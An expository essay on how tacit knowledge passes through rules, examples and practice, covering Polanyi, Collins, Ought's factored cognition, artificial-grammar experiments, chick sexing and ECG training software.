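# Demonstrations, worked examples and apprenticeship as channels for tacit knowledge

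## Tacit knowledge and the problem it sets for short-lived workers

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that a person uses in performing a task but cannot fully state. The usual example is riding a bicycle. David Jones built bicycles that each lacked some normal feature, to find out which features keep the machine upright, and remarked in *The stability of the bicycle* (2006) that almost everyone can ride one, though apparently nobody knows how they do it. Some AI researchers have wanted to divide hard tasks among many workers who each see a short written message, work for a few minutes and remember nothing afterwards. Tacit knowledge is a problem for any such scheme because people acquire it mainly from examples and guided practice.

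In *The Logic of Tacit Inference*, the physical chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi (1966) gives a rule for balancing on a bicycle: a rider who tips by an angle α must steer a curve towards the side of the fall, with a radius r proportional to v²/α, where v is the speed. With gravity (g) included, and for small angles in radians, r ≈ v²/(gα). A cyclist doing 5 metres a second who tips by five degrees therefore needs a curve with a radius of about 29 metres, or about 117 metres at twice the speed. A learner who memorises this rule still falls off. Experts are in the same position once the bicycle changes. ACM Ubiquity's *Why We Don't Know Know-How* describes Destin Sandlin, an expert rider whose welder friends built a bicycle with a gear that turns the wheel the opposite way from the handlebar. Sandlin could not ride it, even though the change can be described in one sentence.

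### Polanyi's account

Polanyi explained the gap by distinguishing two kinds of awareness. A pianist attends to the music and relies on the movements of the fingers. Polanyi calls the first focal awareness and the second subsidiary awareness, and argues that they compete, so a pianist who concentrates on the fingers may freeze. We usually cannot report what we know only by relying on it. An earlier paper, *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962), extended the point from bodily skill to recognition. We can pick out a familiar face at a glance, yet any description of it will fit many other people. The British police of the time had a file of 550 facial features from which a witness could assemble a likeness, but the result served only as one clue among others. In Polanyi's view, diagnosing a disease and naming the species of an insect have the same structure, and medical students struggle for weeks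 before they can see the true shapes in an X-ray of a lung.

Polanyi argued that we can teach these skills even though we cannot put them into words. The teaching works only because the pupil makes an intelligent effort to carry out the instructions. Even a definition by pointing ("that is a beech") leaves the pupil to work out what about the tree makes it a beech. A pupil who manages this has discovered something the teacher could not say. On this account, part of the transfer of skill happens inside the learner, and a teacher can only start that part.

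*Tacit Knowledge*, a background paper from the London School of Economics, points out that Polanyi's word "unspecifiable" could mean that people can follow rules without being able to state them, or, more strongly, that nobody could ever state those rules. The bicycle example supports only the weaker reading, since Polanyi himself wrote the formula down. But he had a further argument that does not depend on any rule being impossible to state. Someone has to understand a statement and apply it, and that act is itself tacit, so "a wholly explicit knowledge is unthinkable". Polanyi imagines a person who has never seen a car and learns a driving manual by heart. The manual becomes useful only as the person sits at the wheel, finds out which object each word refers to, and practises until they no longer have to attend to the text.

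### How much of it could more words remove?

In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, the sociologist Harry Collins thinks the answer depends on why the knowledge is tacit, and he divides tacit knowledge into three kinds.

- **Relational** tacit knowledge is tacit for no deep reason. Somebody is keeping a secret, or does not realise what the other person needs to hear.
- **Somatic** tacit knowledge comes from the way human bodies and brains work, as in cycling.
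- **Collective** tacit knowledge belongs to a society and its shared sense of what is acceptable. Much of a master baker's work can go to a machine, Collins argues, but the judgement of how far a loaf may fall short and still pass cannot.

People could put the relational kind into words, a bit at a time. Collins holds that they could in principle spell out the somatic kind too. Collins sees no way to spell out the collective kind "as far as we can foresee", but leaves open that some future science of the social might find one. Language models have since learned a good deal of social convention, but they learned it from an enormous number of examples rather than from explicit statements of the conventions, so their success does not count against Collins here.

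The relational kind is hard to tell from the others in practice, because people usually need all three at once and because a learner who lacks it feels the same helplessness. Collins encountered this problem in the 1970s, when he studied British laboratories that were trying to build the TEA laser, a new type of gas laser that American laboratories already had working. As *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, a critical article on Collins's later book, recounts, he visited six of the seven laboratories and found that no scientist had succeeded from written sources alone. Everyone who got a laser to work had been in personal contact with someone who had one. Part of the reason was that the electrical lead at the top of the device had to be short. Some early builders did not know this, but they copied a working design, including its short lead, and their lasers worked.

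One sentence about the lead would have repaired the instructions, but nobody knew enough to write it. The critical article questions whether this was knowledge at all, given that nobody had it. That seems a fair objection to calling it knowledge. But if the objection is right, the case is more interesting for understanding how skill is passed on, because it means that a copied example can carry something that neither the giver nor the receiver knows is there.

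The same article objects to Collins's treatment of somatic tacit knowledge. Collins had suggested that cycling is less tacit than Polanyi thought, because a robot with quick enough reactions might ride by following the formula. The article argues that a fact about a robot does not change how a human rider knows what to do. A teacher has reason to agree, because writing down a somatic skill may help an engineer build a machine but does little to help a human beginner.

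### Is it a distinct kind of knowledge?

Some philosophers doubt it. The background is a distinction Gilbert Ryle drew in 1949 between knowing that something is so and knowing how to do something. Ryle argued that the second does not reduce to the first. If acting intelligently always required consulting a proposition first, then consulting that proposition intelligently would require consulting another, and nobody could ever begin to act.

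Jerry Fodor (1968), in *The Appeal to Tacit Knowledge in Psychological Explanation*, defended the view that Ryle had attacked. Fodor asks the reader to imagine a little man in the head who keeps a library. When you want to tie your shoes, he fetches the volume on shoe-tying and pushes a button for each instruction in it. The little man is a placeholder for mechanisms that psychologists had not yet worked out, and Fodor's explanation relies mainly on the stored instructions. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge of Language* gives roughly the following argument that these instructions exist. Suppose that a machine simulates a person's shoe-tying as well as any machine could, by running through a certain sequence of instructions. Since like effects have like causes, the person also ties shoes by running through those instructions, and therefore knows them, even if unable to report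 them.

Fodor accepts that tacit knowledge exists, but claims it is ordinary knowledge of instructions that people happen to be unable to access by introspection. The argument is weak where it infers similar causes from similar effects. A clockwork watch and a quartz watch both tell the time, as LSE notes, but taking one apart would teach you little about the other.

Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson argued in 2001 that all knowing-how is knowing-that, a related conclusion reached by a different route. Their view also faces a difficulty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* describes a non-swimmer whose instructor points at someone in the pool and says, truly, that this is a way for the non-swimmer to swim. The non-swimmer now knows a true proposition about how to swim but may still be unable to do it. Defenders of the view often answer that the person must grasp the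 proposition in a "practical" way, and critics reply that this reintroduces the skill under another name.

Nobody has settled the matter, but a teacher doesn't need to wait for an answer. Even if Fodor is right that the instructions are all in a person's head, the person still cannot put them into words, so a letter from that person will not contain them.

### Rules, examples and practice

A teacher can supply three different things, which are easy to confuse because good teachers supply all of them in the same hour.

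Stated rules are the most portable. A textbook of diagnosis lists the symptoms of each disease, and a coach's maxim fits on a card. Polanyi thought such maxims useful only to someone who could already fit them into a working grasp of the art, and he says the diagnostic textbook is useless to a student who has not learned to apply it at the bedside. Following a rule also takes training. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gilbert Ryle* points out that people follow recipes and maps well or badly, make mistakes, and get better with drill.

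An example is an instance of the thing being taught, such as a labelled rock, a solved equation or a working laser. Its advantage over a rule is that it contains more than anyone has said about it, as the short lead showed. But it also contains irrelevant details. Nothing in a piece of granite distinguishes the features that make it granite from incidental ones such as its shape, so the learner has to work out which are which, usually by seeing more than one example.

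The third supply is practice with correction. The learner makes an attempt and finds out what was wrong with it, either from somebody else or from the result, as when a bicycle tips over. Unlike the other two, this supply can't be fully prepared in advance, because what the learner needs to hear depends on the mistake they have just made. It also takes time, and the same learner has to be there throughout and remember what the last attempt taught. Ryle, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, described the contrast this way: "Truths can be imparted, procedures can only be inculcated." Even Fodor, who holds that all skill rests on instructions, accepts a role for practice. The little man's library has a pamphlet on speaking Latin but none on speaking it fluently, which Fodor says we learn to do by practising.

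### Factored cognition

Factored cognition puts all this under strain. It is a scheme for solving a hard task by splitting it into small parts, done by workers who do not see the whole. The research non-profit Ought (2018) set it out in a talk by Andreas Stuhlmüller. Its basic unit is the workspace, which holds one question and its notes and answers. The person who gets the workspace can write on a scratchpad, reply to the question, or ask sub-questions. Each sub-question goes to a different person, who gets a fresh workspace and may ask further sub-questions, forming a tree of questions and answers under the original. A budget limits the size of the tree.

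The two most important restrictions are that each person works only for a short time, fifteen minutes in Ought's example, and that information passes between workspaces only through questions and answers, which may include pointers (short references to larger objects). Nobody carries anything over from an earlier task. A person, or in later versions an instance of a language model, working under these limits is a bounded worker.

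Short-lived workers can, for example, add up a long list of numbers. The first worker takes the first number off the list, asks someone else for the sum of the rest, and adds the two. The second worker does the same with the shorter list, and so on until the list is empty. None of them needs to see the whole list or know what it is for. Stuhlmüller points out that workers can run any algorithm this way. So if the system cannot solve some problem, the reason will be that the workers could not come up with the right program by combining short tasks, not that they could not run it.

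Ought proposed working this way so that people could supervise an AI system's thinking as well as its results. Researchers usually train AI systems to succeed at a task, and the way of deciding that a system picks up stays implicit. Success therefore does not show whether the system is aligned, meaning that all its thinking goes towards the job its makers intended. If people write out every step, and no step depends on anything outside the written record, then a bad result can come only from a series of steps that people endorsed. Stuhlmüller called this far from a guarantee but a much better place to start. The records would also serve as training data, because they show what a person could see at each moment and what the person then did.

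Two further ideas turn the tree into a plan for building AI. Amplification makes an agent more capable by letting it delegate sub-questions to copies of itself. Repeating this step produces larger trees, which soon become too slow and expensive to run. Distillation trains a fast model to directly produce the answers the tree would have given. That model can then replace the single worker in the next round of amplification.

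### The problem halfway through the textbook

According to Stuhlmüller, the problems that looked hardest for this plan were those for which people normally learn concepts over a long period. For example, a reader who reaches a problem in the middle of a mathematics textbook has already solved many simpler ones and built up concepts and rules of thumb that make the new one approachable. A worker with fifteen minutes has none of that. Adding workers does not obviously help. Two hundred of them can together match a reader's fifty hours, but each starts with only what the reader knew on the first day and whatever the others managed to write down.

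Ought concluded that the system would have to replace the reader's intuitive process with an explicit one, though Stuhlmüller admitted being unsure how. One suggestion was to have workers translate the relevant parts of the book into large, nested representations of their meaning, so that later workers could ask whether one proposition implies another. Stuhlmüller noted that this resembled the older tradition of AI that tried to write intelligence out as symbols and rules. He hoped to succeed where that tradition had failed by allowing computations far too large to run directly, which a trained model would later imitate. Ought's list of test problems included others with the same difficulty. For example, people give up on a puzzle, go to bed, and see the answer in the shower. Similarly, someone checking a politician's claim adjusts an overall impression with each new piece of evidence, using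 heuristics that are hard to put into words.

The textbook is a hard case partly because so little of the missing knowledge is secret or unwritten. The definitions, theorems and worked solutions are already in print, and a pointer could give any worker access to the whole book. The reader learned the rest by doing the exercises, getting some of them wrong, and still being there for the next one. A message can include rules as they stand. It can also include an example, if the example fits, but it is far from clear that a worker who sees it without the reader's earlier practice will learn the same thing from it. A record of someone else's practice can be sent too, but to the worker who receives it, it is one more example. The problem is to determine which of the three (rules, examples or practice) a message can carry in a form that leaves the receiver able to do the task.

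## Picking up hidden structure from examples alone

Psychologists use a laboratory task to study how people learn from examples alone, without stated rules or corrections. People study examples that follow a hidden pattern, then judge whether new cases fit it. In one version, they also tell a partner who never saw the examples what they have learned, which shows how much of their knowledge they can communicate. The psychologist Arthur Reber introduced the task in 1967 and named the process implicit learning, meaning learning that people do unintentionally and that gives them knowledge they find hard to express.

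### The artificial grammar experiment

The examples are strings of letters that come from a finite-state grammar, which is a set of positions with one-way paths between them and a letter on each path. Whoever makes a string starts at the entrance, follows the paths, writes down the letters on the way and stops at an exit. Here is a grammar much smaller than the ones in the experiments:

- At position 1, the entrance, write M and go to position 2, or write V and go to position 3.
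- At position 2, write T and stay there, or write V and go to position 4.
- At position 3, write X and go to position 4.
- At position 4, stop, or write R and go to position 3.

Going from 1 to 2 to 4 gives MV. Staying at position 2 for one extra step gives MTV, and staying for two gives MTTV. Longer routes give MVRX and VXRX. VRX is ungrammatical because a V at the start leads to position 3, where the only available letter is X.

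In a typical experiment, people spend a few minutes memorising strings like these without being told about a grammar. The experimenter then says that the strings followed rules, but not what the rules were, and asks which new strings also follow them. Dienes and Berry (1997) report in their review *Implicit learning* that Reber's participants got 69% right in 1967, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Many later experiments found the same effect, and participants could not fully state the rules. In one, people still beat chance two years after studying the strings for 10 to 15 minutes. When the strings come in random order, people who search for rules usually do no better than people who just memorise, and in one of Reber's experiments they did worse. These learners see only correct examples, whereas trainee chick sexers learn from labelled birds of both sexes.

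### Rules, whole strings or letter pairs

Reber argued that people unconsciously abstract the rules of the grammar while they memorise, and later apply them to the new strings. Lee Brooks proposed in 1978 that people store the strings whole, as exemplars, and accept a new string if it looks enough like one of them. Dulany and colleagues argued in 1984 that people consciously pick up many small, imperfect rules about parts of strings. In *Synthetic Grammar Learning* (1990), Perruchet and Pacteau made that idea more specific by arguing that people mainly know which pairs of letters can stand next to each other.

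Suppose someone has studied MTV, MTTV, MVRX and VXRX from the small grammar above, and now sees MTTVRX. Of its five pairs, MT, TV and RX each occurred twice in the studied strings, and TT and VR each occurred once. A person who relies on familiar pairs therefore correctly accepts the string. The same person rejects VXRT because RT is new, but wrongly accepts VRX because VR and RX are familiar. The three explanations lead to different answers for these strings.

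| New string | Applying the rules | Comparing with whole stored strings | Checking letter pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTTVRX | accept | doubtful, since the nearest studied strings are two letters away | accept |
| VXRT | reject | lean towards accepting, since it is one letter away from VXRX | reject |
| VRX | reject | lean towards accepting, since it is one letter short of MVRX | accept |

In 1992 Vokey and Brooks chose test strings so that closeness to a studied string varied independently of grammaticality. As Perruchet (2008) recounts in *Implicit Learning*, people accepted strings one letter away from a studied string more often than distant strings of the same grammatical status, which supports the exemplar explanation. But they also accepted grammatical strings more often than ungrammatical ones that were equally close, so similarity to a single stored string can't fully explain their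 choices. An experiment that Dienes and Berry describe gives another reason to doubt that explanation. Patients with amnesia were worse than healthy people at recognising the strings they had studied (62% against 72%), yet judged new strings nearly as well (63% against 67%).

Perruchet and Pacteau tested the letter-pair explanation by having one group of students study only separate letter pairs, so that they could not learn any longer pattern. Another group studied whole strings. On test strings that did not begin with an impossible letter, the students who had studied pairs got 61% right and the others got 59%. In a further experiment, some ungrammatical strings contained an impossible pair, while others, such as VRX, contained only possible pairs but had one in the wrong place. The score was the percentage of ungrammatical strings people rejected minus the percentage of grammatical strings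 they rejected, so guessing would give zero. People scored about 20 on strings with an impossible pair and only 7 on strings with a misplaced pair.

Perruchet and Pacteau also found that people could consciously recognise the pairs. They asked students to rate how sure they were that each pair had occurred in the study list, and then simulated a judge who rejects any string containing an unrecognised pair. The simulated score was 18.9, close to the 17.2 that people had scored on the same test. Dulany and colleagues had reached a similar result by asking people to mark the part of each string that made it right or wrong. The marks accounted for people's judgements with no significant remainder.

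Perruchet later concluded that people follow the letter pairs they have seen, but an anagram experiment by Reber and Lewis had seemed to rule this out. People studied strings and then solved anagrams. The frequencies of letter pairs in their solutions matched the frequencies in everything the grammar could generate (a correlation of 0.72), but not those in the strings they had studied (0.04). This suggested that they had learned the underlying grammar. Perruchet and Pacteau found two more ordinary explanations. First, the variance of the pair frequencies was only about a ninth as large in the study list as in the full set, which makes a high correlation hard to obtain. Second, Reber and Lewis had made the anagrams from strings that were missing from the study list, so letters that were rare in the list were common in the anagrams and pushed people towards pairs they had seldom seen.

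Another finding is harder to explain by letter pairs. If the experimenter replaces every letter consistently, so that M always becomes C and X always becomes P, people still beat chance, though they usually do worse than with the original letters. Knowing that MT is a good pair doesn't help once both letters have been replaced. Dienes and Berry report that people who had studied only pairs could not transfer their knowledge to new letters, while people who had studied whole strings could. Letter pairs therefore seem to explain most of the ordinary result, but people learn something extra from whole strings, perhaps including patterns of repeated letters.

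The dispute matters for anyone who wants to pass the knowledge on. Learners can easily write down a list of letter pairs, but if Reber was right, they can't write down what they have learned because they aren't aware of the rules.

### Dictating the knowledge to a partner

Robert Mathews and colleagues (1989) asked people to put what they had learned about a grammar into words. The grammar could generate 177 strings. Druhan and Mathews (1989), who reused the data in *THIYOS*, describe the procedure. Trainees did 200 trials a week for three weeks. On each trial, the trainee chose among five strings, one valid and the others with one, two, three and four wrong letters, and then found out which was valid. After every ten trials, the trainee dictated instructions for a partner, who attempted the same task using only the current instructions, without training strings or feedback. Leaving aside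 message length, the partners were in much the same position as a bounded worker, except that they could remember earlier blocks.

The partners did substantially better than chance. Their scores also rose from block to block in the same way as the trainees' did, so the trainees were putting new knowledge into words as they acquired it. This is strong evidence against the view that people learn an artificial grammar entirely outside awareness. But the partners always did significantly worse than the trainees, so the instructions did not convey everything the trainees knew.

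The instructions were short rules, such as choosing strings that begin with SCT or choosing strings that end in VV, which fits the fragment explanation. Mathews later argued that longer training produces more abstract knowledge. *Implicit acquisition of abstract knowledge about artificial grammar* replies that even after extended training, people had essentially learned which pairs and triples of letters were valid. The trainees' rules also differed from person to person and did not converge after hundreds more examples. Druhan and Mathews suggest that each trainee collected cues until they had enough to choose well, then stopped. Two equally good trainees could therefore send their partners quite different instructions.

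Mathews and colleagues also compared the finite-state grammar with one based on a logical rule. Its strings had eight letters. The first four were chosen at random from T, P and V, and each determined the letter four places later. T required X, P required C, and V required S, so TPPVXCCS is a valid string. Some people only held strings in memory for a few seconds and picked them out from several choices. Others knew there were rules, marked the letters they thought were wrong in faulty strings, and then saw the correct version.

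With the finite-state grammar, both kinds of training led to equally good judgements. With the logical rule, people who had only held strings in memory scored close to chance, even though the rule can be stated in one line of instructions. People who had looked for errors did better, and those who did the memory task first and then the error task did best. The memory task alone probably did so little because a string can break the logical rule without containing an unfamiliar pair of letters. The fifth letter depends on the first letter and not on the fourth, so any of T, P and V can stand next to any of X, C and S.

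### What the instructions left out

The partners' lower scores could mean that the trainees knew things they had not said, or that the partners had misread, forgotten or carelessly applied the instructions. To tell these explanations apart, Druhan and Mathews used a computer program that followed the trainees' dictated rules literally, without omitting or adding any. They picked two trainees at random and translated their instructions from 600 trials into 104 rules for one and 144 for the other.

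When a string fitted several rules, or different rules favoured different strings, the program settled the matter by competition. It first selected the strongest rules that applied. If these disagreed, each made a bid:

B = b(s·S + r·R + v·V)

Here S is the rule's strength, R is its specificity (how many features it specifies) and V is its support (how many of the rules favor the same choice). s, r and v are weights, and b is a constant between 0 and 1. In some runs the program also received feedback. When it did, every rule that had competed lost part of its strength, and received a reward if it had favored the winning choice and that choice was correct. Over time, rules that were right more often than average became stronger and unreliable ones became weaker, but the wording of the rules never changed.

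Druhan and Mathews scored performance by counting the wrong letters in the chosen strings. The five choices on a trial average two wrong letters each, so guessing produces about 20 over a block of ten trials. Without feedback, the program did about as well as the human partners. With feedback it did better, and after three runs through the trials it came close to the original trainees. Druhan and Mathews concluded that the trainees had stated their rules adequately but had left out how much to trust each one. If one string begins with SCT and another ends in VV, a trainee has some sense of which cue to follow, but the partner has only a list of both.

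The program without feedback had every instruction from every earlier block, yet it still only matched people who were using the current instructions. The extra rules did not make up for the missing weights. The comparison isn't perfect, because a human partner may have added ideas of their own.

The evidence that the missing knowledge consisted of weights has limits. Druhan and Mathews modelled only two trainees, and the program went through the same 600 trials repeatedly, so it may partly have adjusted to those particular strings. It also learned its weights from its own practice, so the trainees may have had different ones. The simulation does show that the dictated rules contained nearly enough to reach expert performance once the program had used feedback to weight them.

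Work on confidence suggests that the trainees would have found it difficult to dictate the weights as well. Dienes and Berry describe an experiment by Chan in which people who had memorised examples were barely more confident when they were right than when they were wrong (a correlation of 0.20). People who had searched for rules were just as accurate overall, but their confidence matched their accuracy much more closely (0.54). In another experiment, people who said they were guessing still scored well above chance. Someone who can't tell their good judgements from their bad ones is unlikely to know which of their rules deserve trust. Mathews's trainees had feedback on every trial, though, so they may have had a better idea than the people in these experiments.

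### Skill that arrives before its explanation

Stanley and colleagues (1989) used the same dictation method with a control task. In one version, the learner tried to keep a simulated sugar factory's output at a target by changing the number of workers. Output depended on both the workforce and the previous output, so the same number of workers could produce different amounts of sugar. In the other version, the learner tried to keep a simulated person "very friendly" by choosing how friendly to be, and the same equation determined the person's response. People improve at these tasks with practice, but when Berry and Broadbent asked them how they did it in earlier work, many protested that they could not put it into words.

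Stanley and colleagues asked learners for complete instructions after every block of ten trials and gave the instructions to partners. Some learners improved suddenly, but Dienes and Berry report that their instructions helped partners only if they came about four blocks (some 40 trials) after the improvement. Learners could use what they had learned well before they could explain it. A worker whose session ended soon after such an improvement would leave no useful note about it.

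### When the best rule is already known

Learners who dictate instructions may leave something out or get something wrong. In *When instructions don't help*, Rosedahl, Serota and Ashby (2021) avoided this problem by supplying the best possible rule themselves. Their 58 participants sorted striped discs into two categories, A and B, over 600 trials, with feedback after each one. The stripes varied in thickness and tilt. For some participants, a disc belonged in A if its stripes were both thick and tilted. For others, it belonged in A if its stripes were "more thick than tilted", a comparison that is exact on the experimenters' scales but hard to make by eye. About half of each group heard the rule at the start and saw a reminder after every mistake, while the rest had only the feedback.

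Being told the rule made a large difference when the stripes had to be thick and tilted. Over the last 50 trials, people who were told the rule got 82% right, and those who weren't got 65%. Analysis of their choices suggested that 13 of the 14 people told the rule were using a two-part rule by the end, compared with 3 of the 13 who weren't told. When the task was to compare thickness with tilt, both groups finished at 80%, and the instructions did not detectably change people's strategies. In that task, 12 of the 15 people told the rule and 14 of the 16 who weren't ended up combining the two features as the task required.

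The comparison rule was arguably an unfair instruction because it did not say how many degrees of tilt count as much as a given thickness, but this omission also makes the result relevant. Rosedahl and colleagues point out that a robot able to measure both features could follow the rule easily. The rule is like Polanyi's formula for balancing a bicycle, which is correct but does not help the rider. The finding of no benefit at all is less secure, because the pandemic cut recruitment short of the planned 104 people, and with about 15 people in each relevant group, the study could have missed a moderate benefit.

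Rosedahl and colleagues expect instructions to be of some use in real work of this kind. Radiologists judge calcium deposits in a mammogram by shapes and sizes that are hard to describe. But a novice can do better than guessing by following a simple rule, which is to investigate further if there are five or more deposits in a cubic centimetre of tissue, and can then learn the rest through practice.

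### How much survives being put into words

Dienes, Broadbent and Berry (1991), as summarised by Dienes and Berry, measured how much is lost when people describe what they have learned. People studied grammatical strings for ten minutes, judged 100 test strings and then described as fully as they could how they had done it. They judged 63% correctly, while a simulation using their stated rules got 53%. Guessing gives 50%, so the descriptions preserved 3 of the 13 percentage points that people had gained, or a little under a quarter. McGeorge and Burton (1989) did something similar with a control task, turning people's reported methods into programs where they could. Only about a third of the people reported methods that worked at least as well as they had done themselves.

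These people had to explain themselves after the event. Mathews's trainees had weeks of feedback and dozens of attempts at writing instructions, and a good deal more of their knowledge seems to have reached their partners. Their subject was also easier to write about, because letters and pairs of letters already have names, whereas thickness relative to tilt does not. The share of knowledge that survives can therefore range from most of what matters, when the structure is a rule with nameable parts, to close to nothing, when the judgement rests on a comparison that people can make only by eye. Between these extremes, the artificial grammar experiments suggest that people can state many of their cues but not how to weigh them. Druhan and Mathews's program acquired the weights by applying the rules and using feedback on its errors, which the partners never had the chance to do.

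## Learning to judge images from labelled cases

People who learn from labelled cases look at an image, decide what it shows, find out the right answer and go on to the next. Radiologists learn to read X-rays partly this way, and chick sexers learn to tell male from female chicks by a similar routine with live birds. Unlike the partners in Mathews's grammar experiment, these learners get a correction after every attempt.

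Psychologists call the resulting improvement perceptual learning. *Accelerating expertise* (Kellman and Krasne, 2018) divides it into discovery and fluency. In discovery, learners find the information that matters and learn to ignore the rest. In fluency, they take in that information faster and with less effort.

A weighted sum gives a rough picture of how discovery could work. Suppose a student looking at an X-ray of a hip notices a dark line (x₁), a kink in the outline of the bone (x₂) and the overall brightness of the film (x₃). The student reports a fracture if

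w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃

is above some threshold. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ stand for how much each feature counts, and a beginner may give brightness as much weight as the dark line. Each time the student makes a mistake, the weights shift a little towards values that would have given the right answer. Brightness has nothing to do with fractures, so over many films the shifts in w₃ roughly cancel out, while the shifts in w₁ mostly go the same way. Chen, HolcDorf and colleagues (2017), in *Perceptual training to improve hip fracture identification in conventional radiographs*, assume a more elaborate process of this type, in which later stages of vision learn how much to rely on earlier ones. The student never has to state a weight, or even know that there are any. That makes labelled cases a good way to acquire the very thing that Mathews's trainees left out of their instructions.

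### Fifty-five million chicks

Egg producers want to separate male and female chicks soon after hatching to avoid paying to feed the males. At that age the visible difference is in a bump the size of a pinhead, called the bead, inside the chick's vent. Japanese researchers first worked out how to use it to tell the sexes apart in the 1920s.

For *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, Biederman and Shiffrar (1987) interviewed five professional sexers who had worked full-time for an average of 24 years. They had learned by sexing live birds while experts checked their work, and none remembered seeing a simple diagram. When sexers could not agree on a bird, they cut it open and looked at its sex organs. By their own estimates, the five took about 2.4 months to reach 95% accuracy and two to six years to reach their best, which averaged 99.4% at 960 birds an hour.

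For almost two decades, Biederman had occasionally looked at a published set of 18 pictures of chicks' vents without finding any difference between the males and the females. He and Shiffrar then visited Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks in 50 years, and asked him to circle the part of each picture that mattered. Inside the circles, they could see that the male beads bulged outwards while the female ones were flat or hollow. Carlson agreed when they showed him a sketch.

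To find out how much of the skill this difference explained, they asked 36 students and academics with no experience of chick sexing to judge the 18 pictures, without telling them which answers were right. About half then spent a minute reading instructions to find two large lobes near the bottom of the picture and look at the swelling between or just above their ends. A round swelling, like a ball or a watermelon, meant the chick was male, and a pointed or flat one meant it was female. The instruction sheet included two drawings of each sex. Everyone then judged the same pictures again in a different order.

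The people who read the sheet improved from 60.5% to 84% correct. Those who did not read it fell from 59% to 54%, so seeing the pictures a second time did not help by itself. The five professionals scored 72%.

The novices also began to make the same mistakes as the professionals. Biederman and Shiffrar calculated the share of each group that got each picture right, then correlated the two groups' shares across the 18 pictures. The correlation was .21 before the instructions and .82 afterwards, so the novices' scores accounted for about two-thirds of the variation in the professionals' scores, up from 4%. This is better evidence than the rise in accuracy, because the novices could have improved by using some trick that the professionals did not know.

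A good part of chick sexing fits on one sheet of paper, which counts against the idea that nobody can put the skill into words. In Collins's terms, much of this knowledge was relational, since it had stayed tacit only because nobody had yet written it down in a form a beginner could use. Some sexers already called males "round" and females "pointy", but those words are little use to someone who does not know where to look. Two outsiders produced the sheet by comparing the marks an expert had made on examples, which suggests that asking experts for their rules is not the best way to get them.

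But the novices had not acquired the professionals' full skill. The pictures came from articles meant to illustrate rare and difficult types. When Biederman and Shiffrar weighted each picture by how common its type is, the professionals scored 84% and the instructed novices 90%, though the professionals never missed the most common types. The photographs also put the professionals at a disadvantage, because with a live bird they can squeeze the bead and watch its shape change. All five professionals misjudged one picture in which a hollow bead appeared to bulge.

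Ninety per cent accuracy is also far too low for the job. One hatchery in the 1960s paid sexers one cent for each chick they sexed correctly and charged them 35 cents for each error, so they had to be right more than 97% of the time to earn anything. A sexer with the professionals' best accuracy would have made about 78 cents per hundred chicks, while one with the instructed novices' accuracy would have lost about $2.67.

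The sexers said they spent most of the later years of practice learning rare types. Biederman and Shiffrar suspect that sexers recognise these by comparing them with remembered birds, because the usual difference in the bead is hard to see. They suggest that an album of rare types with the important parts marked could save much of that time, though they did not test one.

### Knowing where to look

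Chick sexers often report that they simply see whether a chick is male. One said of a bird, "There was nothing there but I knew it was a cockerel." Chick sexing has interested some philosophers because it looks like knowledge that the knower cannot justify. In *The art of chicken sexing*, Horsey replies that this is not unusual, since most of us could not say how we recognise a chair or a tiger either.

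Horsey argues that people make such judgements from separate cues even when they seem to take in the whole thing at once. His main evidence comes from reading. Fluent readers feel that they recognise whole words, but when experimenters ask whether "rows" is a flower, they often say yes. They must have been turning the letters into sounds without noticing.

People kept poultry for thousands of years without learning to sex chicks, which is puzzling if recognition is so ordinary. Horsey explains that unconscious learning needs both repeated exposure and attention to the right feature. We notice the useful features of faces and animals without help, but a teacher has to direct our attention to the bead of a chick before we can learn from practice. On this account, the instruction sheet gave the novices a cue that they still had to apply deliberately, whereas Carlson needed to look at each bead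 for only about half a second.

The evidence from reading is indirect, and sexers may still match the rarest types as wholes. But Horsey's account explains why a minute of instruction could achieve what years of looking at the pictures had not.

Pointing out a feature is not always so effective. *Effects of visual art observation on technical skills in novice healthcare learners*, a review, describes work in which novices learned to detect melanoma, a skin cancer, by seeing benign and malignant cases side by side. Teaching them the ABCD rule, a checklist of a mole's asymmetry, border, colour and diameter, had little effect on their accuracy.

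The difference may lie in what people must judge to apply the rule. Biederman and Shiffrar note that a bulge looks like a bulge from almost any angle, while people are slow and inaccurate at judging matters of degree, such as how curved a line is. The irregularity of a mole's border is a matter of degree, as was the tilt of the stripes in Rosedahl's experiment. If this is right, a written rule will help most when it specifies where to look and a difference that is either present or absent.

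### Perceptual learning modules

A junior doctor in a hospital sees common conditions repeatedly and rare ones hardly ever, in an order not chosen for teaching, and may wait days to learn whether a diagnosis was right. Philip Kellman, Sally Krasne and colleagues have built software, called perceptual and adaptive learning modules, to provide the same experience much faster and in a better order.

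One of their modules teaches people to read electrocardiograms (ECGs), tracings of the heart's electrical activity. Its 415 tracings cover 15 diagnoses. The learner sees a tracing and has 30 seconds to choose one of four answers. The software then shows the right answer, describes the features that distinguish it, and points to them with arrows on the tracing. Each diagnosis has enough tracings from different patients that learners seldom see the same one twice, so they can't do well by memorising them.

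The software chooses the next diagnosis according to how accurately and quickly the learner has been answering. Another example of the same diagnosis comes up soon after a wrong answer, somewhat later after a right but slow answer, and later still after a quick right answer. At least three other tracings always come in between. Kellman and Krasne reason that the best time to see a category again is when the learner can still recognise it, but only with some effort. Once the learner has identified three examples of a diagnosis in a row, each within 15 seconds, the software stops showing that diagnosis. The module ends when no diagnoses are left.

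*Mastering Electrocardiogram Interpretation Skills Through a Perceptual and Adaptive Learning Module*, by Krasne, Stevens and colleagues, describes a module that third-year medical students took an average of 88 minutes to finish. Kellman and Krasne report that these students' accuracy on new tracings rose from 54% to 86%, and that the share they got right within 15 seconds rose from 30% to 66%. Fourth-year students who had never used the module scored only 58% and 33% before they started it, despite a further year of clinical training. Fourth-years who had used it about a year earlier scored 67% and 50%, so much of the benefit had faded, but not all of it.

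Even the most senior residents (qualified doctors in specialist training) improved greatly. They recognised an enlarged right ventricle within 15 seconds 11% of the time before the module and 61% of the time afterwards.

The study's main weakness is that it had no control group that spent the same time on another kind of ECG teaching. Kellman also holds patents on the method and founded a company that develops it. The module combines stated rules, arrows, examples and practice, so we cannot tell from the results how much the examples contributed. Krasne and colleagues do not present the module as a replacement for ordinary teaching, and they expect learners to study the physiology and the rules first.

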